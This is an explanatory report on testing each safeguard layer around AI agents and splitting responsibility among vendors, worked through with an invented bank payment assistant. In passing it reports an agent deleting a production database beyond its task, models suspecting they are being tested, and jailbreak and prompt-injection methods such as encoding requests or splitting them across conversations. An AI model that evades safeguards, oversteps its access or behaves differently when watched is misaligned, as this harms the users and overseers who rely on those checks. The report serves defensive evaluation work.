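# Verifying that each safeguard layer in an AI system catches failures, and dividing responsibility among vendors

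## What safeguard layers are, and which company runs each one

A safeguard layer is a mechanism meant to prevent, detect or stop a particular kind of failure in an AI system. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for malware, a spending limit, and an employee who must approve a payment before money leaves an account. Companies that run AI systems usually put several layers in sequence, which engineers call defence in depth, so that one layer may catch a failure that another has missed.

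Most of the AI systems this report covers are built around a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and writes answers to what users type. When connected to software tools, the model can also run commands, send messages or move money. A model that does this with little supervision is called an agent. The safeguard layers around an agent often belong to different companies, which makes it hard to tell whether the layers work and even harder to tell who is responsible for checking.

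### The layers, from the model outwards

The innermost layer is the model's trained refusals. The developer trains the model towards answers that people rate highly, and also invents attacks and trains the model to withstand them, which is called adversarial training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes adversarial training as almost ubiquitous among leading models. The model can base a refusal on the meaning of a request and everything earlier in the conversation, but not on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the person typing owns the account. Attackers can also get around refusals. The report's examples include writing requests in Morse code or Swahili, and splitting a harmful task into innocent questions for separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding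 new ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, report that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, which means feeding the model text written to defeat its safeguards.

The next layer consists of classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. The classifier is often a guard model, a separate AI model that sorts text into allowed and not allowed. It receives little besides the text, so it may miss an encoded answer or one harmless-looking piece of a larger plan. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that providers also monitor the model's reasoning, the working notes it produces before answering, because these may reveal unsafe compliance even when the visible answer is encoded or translated. Only a company with access to those notes can do this. A guard model can also share the weaknesses of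 the model it guards. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) advises against using the same model to guard itself, and Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that an injected instruction that fools the agent may also fool the model used as a judge.

Limits on tools and permissions, by contrast, check actions and ignore text. A rule that an agent may read files only in one folder applies however persuasive the prompt is. But such rules don't account for purpose, so they treat a £200 payment to a thief the same as one to a landlord. Limits also loosen with use, as people click "always allow" and never tighten them again. Wang and colleagues cite the coding company Replit's agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025 after an overly broad configuration gave it write access during a development task. For agents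 that make payments, *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in automated commerce, recommends enforcing the spending limit where the system signs the payment or holds the credentials, so that the component that decides what to pay never holds the keys.

Monitoring covers many conversations and actions by the same account or agent, so it can detect a slow pattern that no single message reveals. The *SoK* survey lists cumulative drift as one thing to watch for and includes circuit breakers that halt trading when something looks wrong. Because a pattern takes time to become visible, part of the harm may be done before monitoring detects it.

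Human approval requires a person to agree before an action goes ahead. That person may have information that no machine in the chain has, such as that the customer is on holiday. But people see only what the screen shows them, and they tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that review quality declines at high volume.

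Incident response is the last layer. Responders stop the agent, revoke its access, recover what they can and repair the fault. They depend on a report or an alarm reaching them, and they can't reverse some losses. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of secret information, which can't be made secret again once it is disclosed.

### The companies, and a bank

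The developer makes the model and trains it to refuse certain requests. A cloud host may run the model on its own servers and sell access to it, sometimes with different settings. A guard-model vendor sells the classifier. The integrator combines the model, classifier and tools into a product, and the deployer provides that product to customers or staff. An outside evaluator tests some or all of the system, using whatever access the other companies grant. One company may fill several of these roles.

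Two firms that use the same AI product can have different safeguard layers on, depending on how they buy access. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that on several subscription plans its coding agent would by default rely on an automatic check instead of asking users to approve each command. As Hyrax reported, the mode stayed opt-in for enterprise customers and for those who reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

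From here on, this report uses an invented example. A bank offers its customers an assistant that can make payments. Developer A supplies the model. Vendor B supplies the guard model, which reads each request. Integrator C built the product and set the permission limits, such as how much the assistant may send and to whom. The bank is the deployer, and its staff approve large payments by hand. The assistant handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are fraudulent. Some come from criminals who have taken over a customer's account, and others start with a forged invoice containing hidden instructions to pay a stranger.

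### Defence in depth and its picture

The idea is much older than AI, and nuclear engineers have long used it in their designs. Its best-known illustration comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. He compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, whose holes are weaknesses that open, close and move. Harm gets through only when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are momentary mistakes, such as a bank clerk's hasty approval. Others exist for months without causing harm, such as a payment limit that someone set too high.

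Reason's Swiss cheese model explains why imperfect layers are still worth having. It fits fraud less well than it fits hospital accidents because, as Perneger observed in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), it draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. A fraudster tries one wording after another until one gets through every layer.

The arithmetic behind layering is short. The miss rate of a layer is the share of harmful requests reaching it that it lets through. If the layers have miss rates $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n$ and fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

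$$m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_n.$$

Two layers that each miss one in ten failures would together miss one in a hundred if they fail independently. In practice, few people know their layers' miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The layers also may not fail independently, since one weakness can run through several of them, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) stresses.

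Some of what passes for defence in depth is a single layer, which *From Alignment to Access Control* compares to a donut. Extra training may shrink the hole, and a polite instruction in the prompt may help a little, but no other layer covers it. When Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national safety frameworks in 2024, they found adjustments to the model and weak tests of it, but no mention of independent guards. They compared this to a fox guarding the henhouse. Since then, systems that combine trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors have become increasingly common, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

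### When a layer may be counted

Chemical engineers had the same problem decades ago. Review teams listed every safeguard in a plant, including ones that only partly worked or that depended on each other, so they overestimated the plant's protection. Their remedy was layer of protection analysis. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its cause arises, and multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failing when needed, which corresponds to an AI safeguard's miss rate. A safeguard is included in the calculation only if it meets four conditions, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, established in 1993. *Introduction to Layer of Protection Analysis* (Summers, 2002) sets out these conditions.

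**Specificity.** The layer must be able to detect a specified hazardous event and either prevent it or reduce its harm. The same safeguard may count as a layer for one hazard and not for another, as Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* explains. If vendor B trained its guard model to spot hate speech and weapons recipes, the model does not count as a layer against forged invoices. The bank's clerks do not count as a layer against small frauds, because they never see them. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) describes a real case from 2023, when Samsung engineers pasted proprietary source code into ChatGPT. The model's safety training did not prevent this, because the hazard was in what the engineers entered.

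A layer must be **independent** of the event that starts the accident, of any other layer's failure, and of whatever caused that failure. Summers gives the example of an alarm that takes its reading from the control loop whose failure caused the problem. Such an alarm gets no credit as a safeguard. The bank would have the same problem if a clerk approved payments from a summary that the assistant wrote, because a forged invoice that fooled the assistant would also make the summary wrong. Giving the clerk the original invoice and the payee's account history would remove that particular dependence.

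**Dependability.** The layer must reduce the risk by a known and specified amount. Calling a filter "strong" does not meet this condition, and a figure from another plant may not either. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), the first two of whom originated the method, complain in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that users pick values from a list without validating them. Copying a guard model's published score into the bank's risk file would be the same mistake, unless someone had tested the guard on the bank's own kind of request.

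**Auditability.** The layer's design must permit regular checks that it still works. For vendor B's guard, this means the bank can send it test cases, see each verdict and know which version produced it. According to Primatech, the Center later proposed a longer list of attributes, which added a requirement that someone review and approve changes before they take effect. This matters a good deal for AI because a vendor that updates its guard overnight replaces the layer the bank tested.

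The method has limits even in the industry it came from. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), judged the method poorly suited to complex systems and the independence of human operators hard to demonstrate. Bridges and colleagues are stricter, saying that when layers are not independent, the analyst must replace the simple multiplication with a fuller technique, such as a fault tree. The layers in an AI payment system are probably not independent, but the four conditions are still useful there as an initial test, even where the multiplication is unsafe.

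### Existing, running and catching

People often confuse whether a safeguard layer exists, whether it ran, and whether it caught failures. A contract or configuration file can show that a guard model exists, and a log with a verdict for every request can show that it ran. To show that it catches fraud, someone needs requests known to be fraudulent and a count of how many the guard model stopped.

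Relief valves show how much the claims can differ. A relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting only if the shut-off valves on either side of it are open. Plants tag those shut-off valves to certify that staff have sealed them open. Bridges and colleagues report that when several companies checked, roughly 1 to 4 per cent of the tagged valves were closed. The relief valves themselves failed at a rate of 0.1 to 2 per cent, so the shut-off valves were often the greater danger. The committee writing the industry's guidelines decided that a relief valve with shut-off valves beside it should be assumed to fail one time in ten until independent auditing showed a lower rate.

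Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for human approval of actions at run time, 16 let users set the agent's scope, and 14 used written policies. None relied on an AI judge to decide whether an action matched the user's intent. The researchers take this as evidence that people provide a minimum level of reliability that automated judges cannot match. But the count shows only that 15 products ask for human approval, not that the approval catches failures.

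Anthropic's figures are relevant to the third claim. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but this proves little alone because most commands are harmless. Hyrax reports that in a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, people caught 143, or 13.6 per cent, while the automatic classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A common rule of thumb in process safety is that each layer should cut risk at least tenfold. The classifier cut it about ninefold, and people cut it by a factor of less than 1.2, although a log would have shown the human layer running every time.

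The bank's clerks may still be useful. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so people do seem to read what they think is worth reading. A clerk with a few large payments to examine may do far better than a programmer with dozens of prompts. Nobody will know until someone puts fraudulent payments into the clerk's queue as a test and counts how many the clerk catches.

For the bank, the evidence behind each claim would look something like this.

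| Layer | It exists | It ran | It caught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals (A) | A's documentation for the model | Model version in the log of each request | Share of known fraud attempts refused on the bank's own tasks |
| Guard model (B) | Contract and configuration | A verdict for each of the 100,000 requests | Verdicts on requests that later proved fraudulent |
| Permission limits (C) | The file of rules | A record of each payment checked | Results of attempts to exceed or bypass the limits |
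| Approval by hand (bank) | Written procedure | Name and time on each approval | Share of planted frauds rejected |

The right-hand column takes the most work to fill in, and ordinary operation provides little of the data for it. If all four layers let everything through, the assistant would still handle 99,990 of its 100,000 daily requests correctly.

### Two problems for the bank

So the bank has to find out whether each layer works against payment fraud, both alone and with the others. This is technically difficult because fraud is rare and attackers are inventive.

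Dividing responsibility also means deciding who must show that each layer works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, and note that the American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software separately. Developer A does not know every way customers will use its model, so those who build the application have to analyse the hazards, even though they cannot look inside the model. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* adds that incentives are a problem, because often one party pays for the protection while another bears the risk of its failure. Vendor B would pay for a better test of its guard, but the bank or its customer would lose the money if the guard failed. Contracts and law can shift those burdens, but someone still has to measure how well the guard works. The bank will usually learn which payments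 were frauds, because customers complain. A and B can record each request and what their models did with it, but they need the bank's list of frauds to tell which verdicts were wrong.

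## Setting a target for one layer and testing it alone

The bank can use its list of confirmed frauds to run a test. Suppose it starts with vendor B's guard model and wants to know whether the guard counts as a layer against payment fraud. The bank has to decide what the guard should catch and how often it may fail, test it separately from the other layers, and decide how long to trust the result.

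In February 2025, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading AI models, published a five-step procedure for this called *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards it will use, collects evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an imaginary developer and adds a way to turn test results into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The institute's list of its red-team publications up to 23 November 2026 includes no later edition of either document.

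Both documents are written for developers who want to stop people from misusing a model, but a bank can follow the same steps for a layer it buys from someone else.

### Naming the failure

A developer can start from its usage rules. In the Institute's example, a rule against malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The developer should also write down which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. The bank's first draft might require the guard to flag any request to pay someone the customer did not mean to pay. The bank might assume that the attacker is a criminal who has taken over an account or hidden instructions in an invoice, can send many requests from several accounts, and has no help inside the bank.

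A guard that sees only the text of a request can't always tell a thief from the account's owner, because a thief in a stolen account may type "pay £400 to J. Smith" exactly as the owner would. The bank must either give the guard more information, such as whether the payee is new and whether the customer has changed phones, or assign account takeover to another layer. From here on, we assume the bank supplies the extra information.

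A vendor's statement of scope can settle some of this early. Anthropic describes what the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model should and should not block. The classifiers sort requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk uses that serve both attackers and defenders, and benign uses. They do not cover general financial crimes, or fraud and scams that involve no hacking, although separate classifiers block some of the excluded topics. The cybersecurity classifiers therefore fail the specificity condition for forged invoices.

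The plan, the Institute's second step, should also cover maintenance, which keeps a safeguard effective over time. It should name the person who will add newly discovered frauds to the guard's training data and set a deadline for adding them.

### Choosing a miss rate and a false alarm rate

The bank can work out a tolerable miss rate from the annual loss it will accept. Suppose there are 10 fraudulent payment attempts a day, averaging £500 each. Each percentage point of misses then costs about £18,000 a year if no other layer stops the payments. A bank that will accept a loss of about £20,000 a year therefore needs a miss rate of no more than about 1%. If the average payment were £5,000, the limit would be about 0.1%.

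The false alarm rate needs its own limit because honest requests far outnumber fraudulent ones. Suppose B's guard catches 95% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. Each day it flags about 9.5 of the 10 frauds and about 1,000 of the 99,990 honest requests, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is a fraud. If a clerk needs three minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 50 hours a day, and the clerks will soon start approving requests out of habit.

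For this bank, reducing false alarms may be worth more than catching a little more fraud. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop another 0.4 frauds a day. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would remove about 950 false alerts a day, and roughly one in six remaining alerts would be a fraud. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that a classifier flagged 0.05% of requests on Anthropic's live traffic, so such a rate is possible for some tasks. That classifier looked for requests about weapons, which may be easier to tell from ordinary conversation than forged invoices are from real ones.

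The two rates are linked because both depend on a threshold. A guard model typically gives each request a score and flags it if the score passes the threshold, so a stricter threshold flags more fraud but also more honest customers. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Vendor B should give the bank both rates at the same threshold, because a guard could reach a miss rate of zero by blocking every payment.

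### Isolating the layer

If the assistant refuses to pay a forged invoice, the refusal may come from developer A's training, B's guard or integrator C's limits. To test the guard alone, the bank can send requests straight to it and record each verdict. A's trained refusals are harder to isolate because they are part of the model. C can test them in a copy of the assistant that has the guard and limits switched off and no access to real money.

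Some attacks would fail even with no safeguards, and the bank should not count those as catches. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a sample of attack prompts from a red-teaming exercise and replayed them against Anthropic's model with different layers switched on.

| Layers switched on | Share of attack prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
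| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Although 86% of the attacks failed against trained refusals, 84% failed without any safeguard. Trained refusals therefore let through about seven in eight of the attacks that could succeed. Sharma and colleagues found a similar rate in another test, where they first discarded prompts that failed on an unprotected model. A model with only trained refusals let through 86% of the rest.

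In the last row of the table, the output classifier cut successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, but it did so on attacks that had already got past the input classifier. Its miss rate on all attacks could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models allow this kind of comparison. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. In the June 2026 system card for the earlier version, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes Fable's result to its classifiers, which detected the cybersecurity requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. The difference between Fable and Mythos is therefore due to the safeguards, although ordinary test questions do not try to get past a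 classifier.

Some layers get in the way of testing others. If the system keeps banning red-teamers' accounts, they spend their time opening new ones and learn little about the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues would therefore turn off bans in the main test, tell the red-teamers when a ban would have happened, and add a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team would set the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

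Testing a layer alone can also miss faults in how it connects to the rest of the system. During the red-teaming of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, one report seemed to show a completely successful attack. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) through after the classifier had correctly flagged the output. The bank should therefore send some test frauds through the whole assistant and check that the money for a flagged payment stays in the account.

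### How many test cases are enough

Suppose B's guard flags all 300 forged invoices in a test. The bank cannot conclude that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is

$$(1-m)^n.$$

A guard that misses 1% of frauds has a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, chance of catching all 300 frauds in the test, and a worse guard has a smaller chance. If the guard catches all 300, the bank can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

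| Independent trials with no misses | Miss rate supported, with 95% confidence | Time to collect that many real frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | below about 5% | 6 days |
| 300 | below about 1% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | below about 0.1% | 300 days |

One miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. To support a 1% limit despite one miss, the bank would need about 470 trials. It should choose the number of trials before it starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the bank keeps adding trials until the result looks good.

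The right-hand column shows why rare events make testing difficult. The bank would have to wait ten months for 3,000 real frauds, even if it eventually recognised every one, and by then B would probably have changed the guard. So the bank has to write most of its test cases itself, and those may differ from the frauds that criminals will attempt.

Invented cases are also rarely independent. If a tester writes 30 forged invoices and makes ten versions of each by changing names and amounts, the guard may treat all ten versions alike. The bank then has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and a perfect score supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%. Testing more ways of committing the fraud would help more than adding further copies.

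Estimating false alarms is much easier, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. A random sample of 10,000 requests, a tenth of one day's traffic, would be enough to measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The bank can run the guard on live requests without letting it block anything (a "shadow deployment"). Cunningham and colleagues got their 0.05% figure this way, from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

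### Fixed tests and determined opponents

Passing a fixed test set does not show that the guard will stop an adversary. The confidence limits above apply to frauds like those in the test, drawn at random, but a fraudster does not choose at random. If the guard misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. The fraudster can then reuse whatever worked, so the guard's miss rate for that person may be close to 100% until someone repairs it.

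Fixed test sets are still useful for comparing versions, because every version faces the same cases. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards.) The miss rate of the trained refusals on that set therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is strong evidence that the newer model handles those attacks better, but it doesn't show the miss rate against someone who has studied Astra. OpenAI also bases its broader claim that Astra is more robust on internal and external jailbreak testing and repair.

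A fixed test set can be very narrow. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique behind that summer's US export controls in over 99% of cases. This is a sensible test of a repair, but it covers only one known technique, and the next attacker will use a different one.

The developer must also keep the test cases out of the guard's training data. The bank could give B half of its confirmed frauds for training and keep the other half secret for testing. Even then, whoever picks the attacks has a lot of influence over the result. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study of how the choice of attacks can make tests of monitors misleading.

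Planted cases are made-up frauds that the bank mixes into real work to test whether a layer catches fraud under ordinary conditions, such as when a clerk approves payments late on a Friday. The bank can plant only a few without disrupting the work, so they give only a rough miss rate. Any planted payment that gets through must go to an account the bank controls.

Human red-teamers look for failures that nobody has put in a test set. An adaptive tester watches how the guard responds and changes the next attempt, as a fraudster would, rather than only trying a list of known attacks. Such tests show that a weakness exists and roughly how much effort it takes to find. They do not give a miss rate for ordinary fraud, because the testers concentrate on the weakest places. Programs can also do this work. In February 2026 the Institute described an automated technique that produces general-purpose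 attacks against the best-defended systems.

### Results for Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have been through several of these tests. Their developers write rules about permitted and forbidden content, use a language model to generate examples from the rules, and train classifiers on the examples. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most forbidden questions in a subject.

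For the first version, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 actively took part, together spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model's, and in some of the best-scoring reports, participants had exploited the automated grader more than the classifiers.

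The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which at the bank would mean blocking 44,000 requests a day. The researchers then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and stopped 95% of attacks in a fixed set that included new techniques. But in early 2025, the evidence for this version came from automated tests. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming had been done on the prototype, which was too strict to use.

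Cunningham and colleagues filled that gap in 2026 by having people attack systems with low false alarm rates. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The last column of this table gives the 95% range calculated from the counts, assuming every attempt is independent.

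| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest in the table, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the four. But the counts alone are too small to establish that. If the production version were as weak as the previous design, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because one person's attempts are not independent of each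 other and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. The stronger evidence of progress is that the production version achieved this result while flagging only 0.05% of traffic and needing far less computing power.

Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage version that got detailed answers to every question. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. So if B tells the bank that its guard survived a bounty programme, the bank should ask who took part and what tools they had.

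### Measuring expert time

The time red-teamers take to break a safeguard can be used to measure its strength. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

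That figure comes from one pair of models and one well-defended subject. For another model, the Institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for a different kind of harmful request. Two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold on the same category. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. A bank that hears "seven hours" from developer A should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the safeguards against payment fraud.

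In June 2026 the Institute tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5. SC Media reported that the Institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to harmful actions with several steps, but it did not complete long attacks. The Institute warned that these were interim results from a short testing period and that it had substantially adapted its methods. The times therefore do not measure how robust Fable is relative to other models, and the difference between two days and the earlier seven hours does not show how much safeguards have improved.

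### From hours to a decision

How many hours are enough depends on what the attacker gains. Clymer and colleagues start with harmful requests that experts choose to represent a particular route to harm. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, which gives a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to bans, combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the test.

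The result goes into what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The expected annual harm is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of serious attempts a year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the probability of success for someone who spends time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ with no assistant and again with the protected assistant, and the difference is the added risk. Safeguards lower the risk by delaying people. If evading them takes 40 days, someone willing to spend 60 days makes only as much progress as they would have made in 20 days without safeguards.

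Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. Half the people give up after 20 days and half after 60. With no AI assistant, their chances of success are 1% and 4% respectively, so 2.5 attempts succeed on average. With an unprotected assistant, the chances rise to 10% and 20%, and 15 succeed. With safeguards that take 40 days to evade, people who stop at 20 days have a 1% chance and people who stop at 60 have a 10% chance. That gives 5.5 successes, so the protected assistant adds 3. If the developer had set a limit of 5 extra successes a year, it could release the assistant. A new attack that removed the delay would raise the number of extra successes to 12.5, and the developer would have to respond.

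Clymer and colleagues require such a developer to withhold the assistant if the estimated risk is above the limit, keep red-teaming after release, and correct the system within one month when a test predicts that the risk will pass the limit, possibly by restricting access. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards failed completely, so one month was fast enough. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary and the whole exercise a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of them from expert judgement. But it lets people see which assumption drives the decision and argue about it.

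The method works best when an attacker needs weeks of help, because the developer then has time to react. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Payment fraud is one such threat. If criminals control 40 accounts and the assistant can send £500 from each, one working attack could bring in £20,000 in an afternoon, which would be well worth seven hours of an expert's time. The bank therefore needs a much faster rule. For example, if a tester or a criminal finds an attack that works repeatedly, C could lower the payment limit within the hour and keep it low until B has repaired and retested the guard.

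### When a model recognises a test

All these estimates assume that a layer behaves the same way in testing as in use. Clymer and colleagues claim this explicitly in their safety case. In May 2025, they supported it partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing.

That support needs renewing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

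A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, but if A's model refuses a suspicious invoice in a test and pays a similar one for a customer, the bank's measured miss rate will be too low. The measured rate for B's guard could also be too low, even if the guard doesn't recognise the test, because invented frauds often look different from real ones. An invoice from "Example Supplies Ltd" for exactly £1,000 may be easier to flag than one a criminal would send. C's payment limit is simpler to test because a rule that blocks payments above £500 applies equally to test and real payments.

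The bank can make its planted cases from past frauds, put them in accounts with ordinary histories, and send them at ordinary times. It can also rerun harmless requests from live traffic in its test format. If A's model refuses more of them the second time, the format is affecting the result. Anthropic supplements its tests with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings. A bank that buys access to a model cannot do most of that itself, so realistic planted cases are more important for it.

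### When the result expires

A test result applies only to the version and threshold of the layer that was tested, and vendors change both. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 by July 2026. For Fable 5.1 in September, it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and reduced false positives compared with Fable 5 at launch. In November, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. A customer who tested Fable in June would have needed new results at least three times by the end of the year.

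The drop in blocks cannot confirm that claim. B's guard raises about 1,010 alerts a day at the bank, of which only 9.5 are frauds. If an update made the guard miss every fraud, the daily total would fall to about 1,000, and nobody would notice. A large fall in alerts helps honest customers, but the bank has to rerun the fraud tests to learn whether the miss rate has changed.

Test results can also become outdated even if the layer doesn't change. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity rates a jailbreak by how much it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide. A jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but it now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. For the bank, a failure could instead become more serious if a new tool lets criminals produce convincing invoices by the thousand.

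The Institute recommends regular reassessment, while Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, for example through a bounty programme. The bank could rerun its fixed set before accepting any change to A's model, B's guard, the threshold or the assistant's instructions. If the miss rate had risen from 1% to 5%, a set of 300 cases would show about 15 misses instead of 3. The bank could also plant a few frauds every week and hire red-teamers every three months, or sooner after a major change.

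The Institute's last step is a decision, and the bank should record enough for someone else to check it. An entry for a guard that passed might look like this:

> Guard version 4.2 was tested alone, at a threshold of 0.80, on 300 independent forged invoices that B had not seen. It missed none, so its miss rate on invoices of this kind is below about 1% with 95% confidence. It raised false alarms on 1.0% of 10,000 live requests, plus or minus 0.2 points. One expert found a repeatable way past the guard after six hours. B fixed the flaw, and the expert could not get through in ten more hours. Account takeover was not tested. These results are valid for 90 days, or until the version, the threshold or the data we send to the guard changes.

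## Testing the layers together

Even with a record like this for every layer, the bank would not know what share of frauds gets past all of them. This share, the residual failure rate, depends on whether the layers miss the same frauds.

### Why miss rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose the bank is thinking of buying another guard model to run alongside B's, and each guard misses 10% of forged invoices. Multiplying the two rates, as before, gives 1%, but only if an invoice that fools one guard is no more likely than any other to fool the other guard. When both guards check the same requests, the share that gets past both is

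$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the guards fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same invoices. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the share of frauds that both guards miss is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5%. With 10 frauds a day, the bank would lose about 200 payments a year, compared with 37 if the guards failed independently.

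Real guards can be about this correlated. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which they should have blocked. Two AI judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the dangerous actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Judges from different vendors were about as correlated, so the bank can't assume that guards from two companies are independent.

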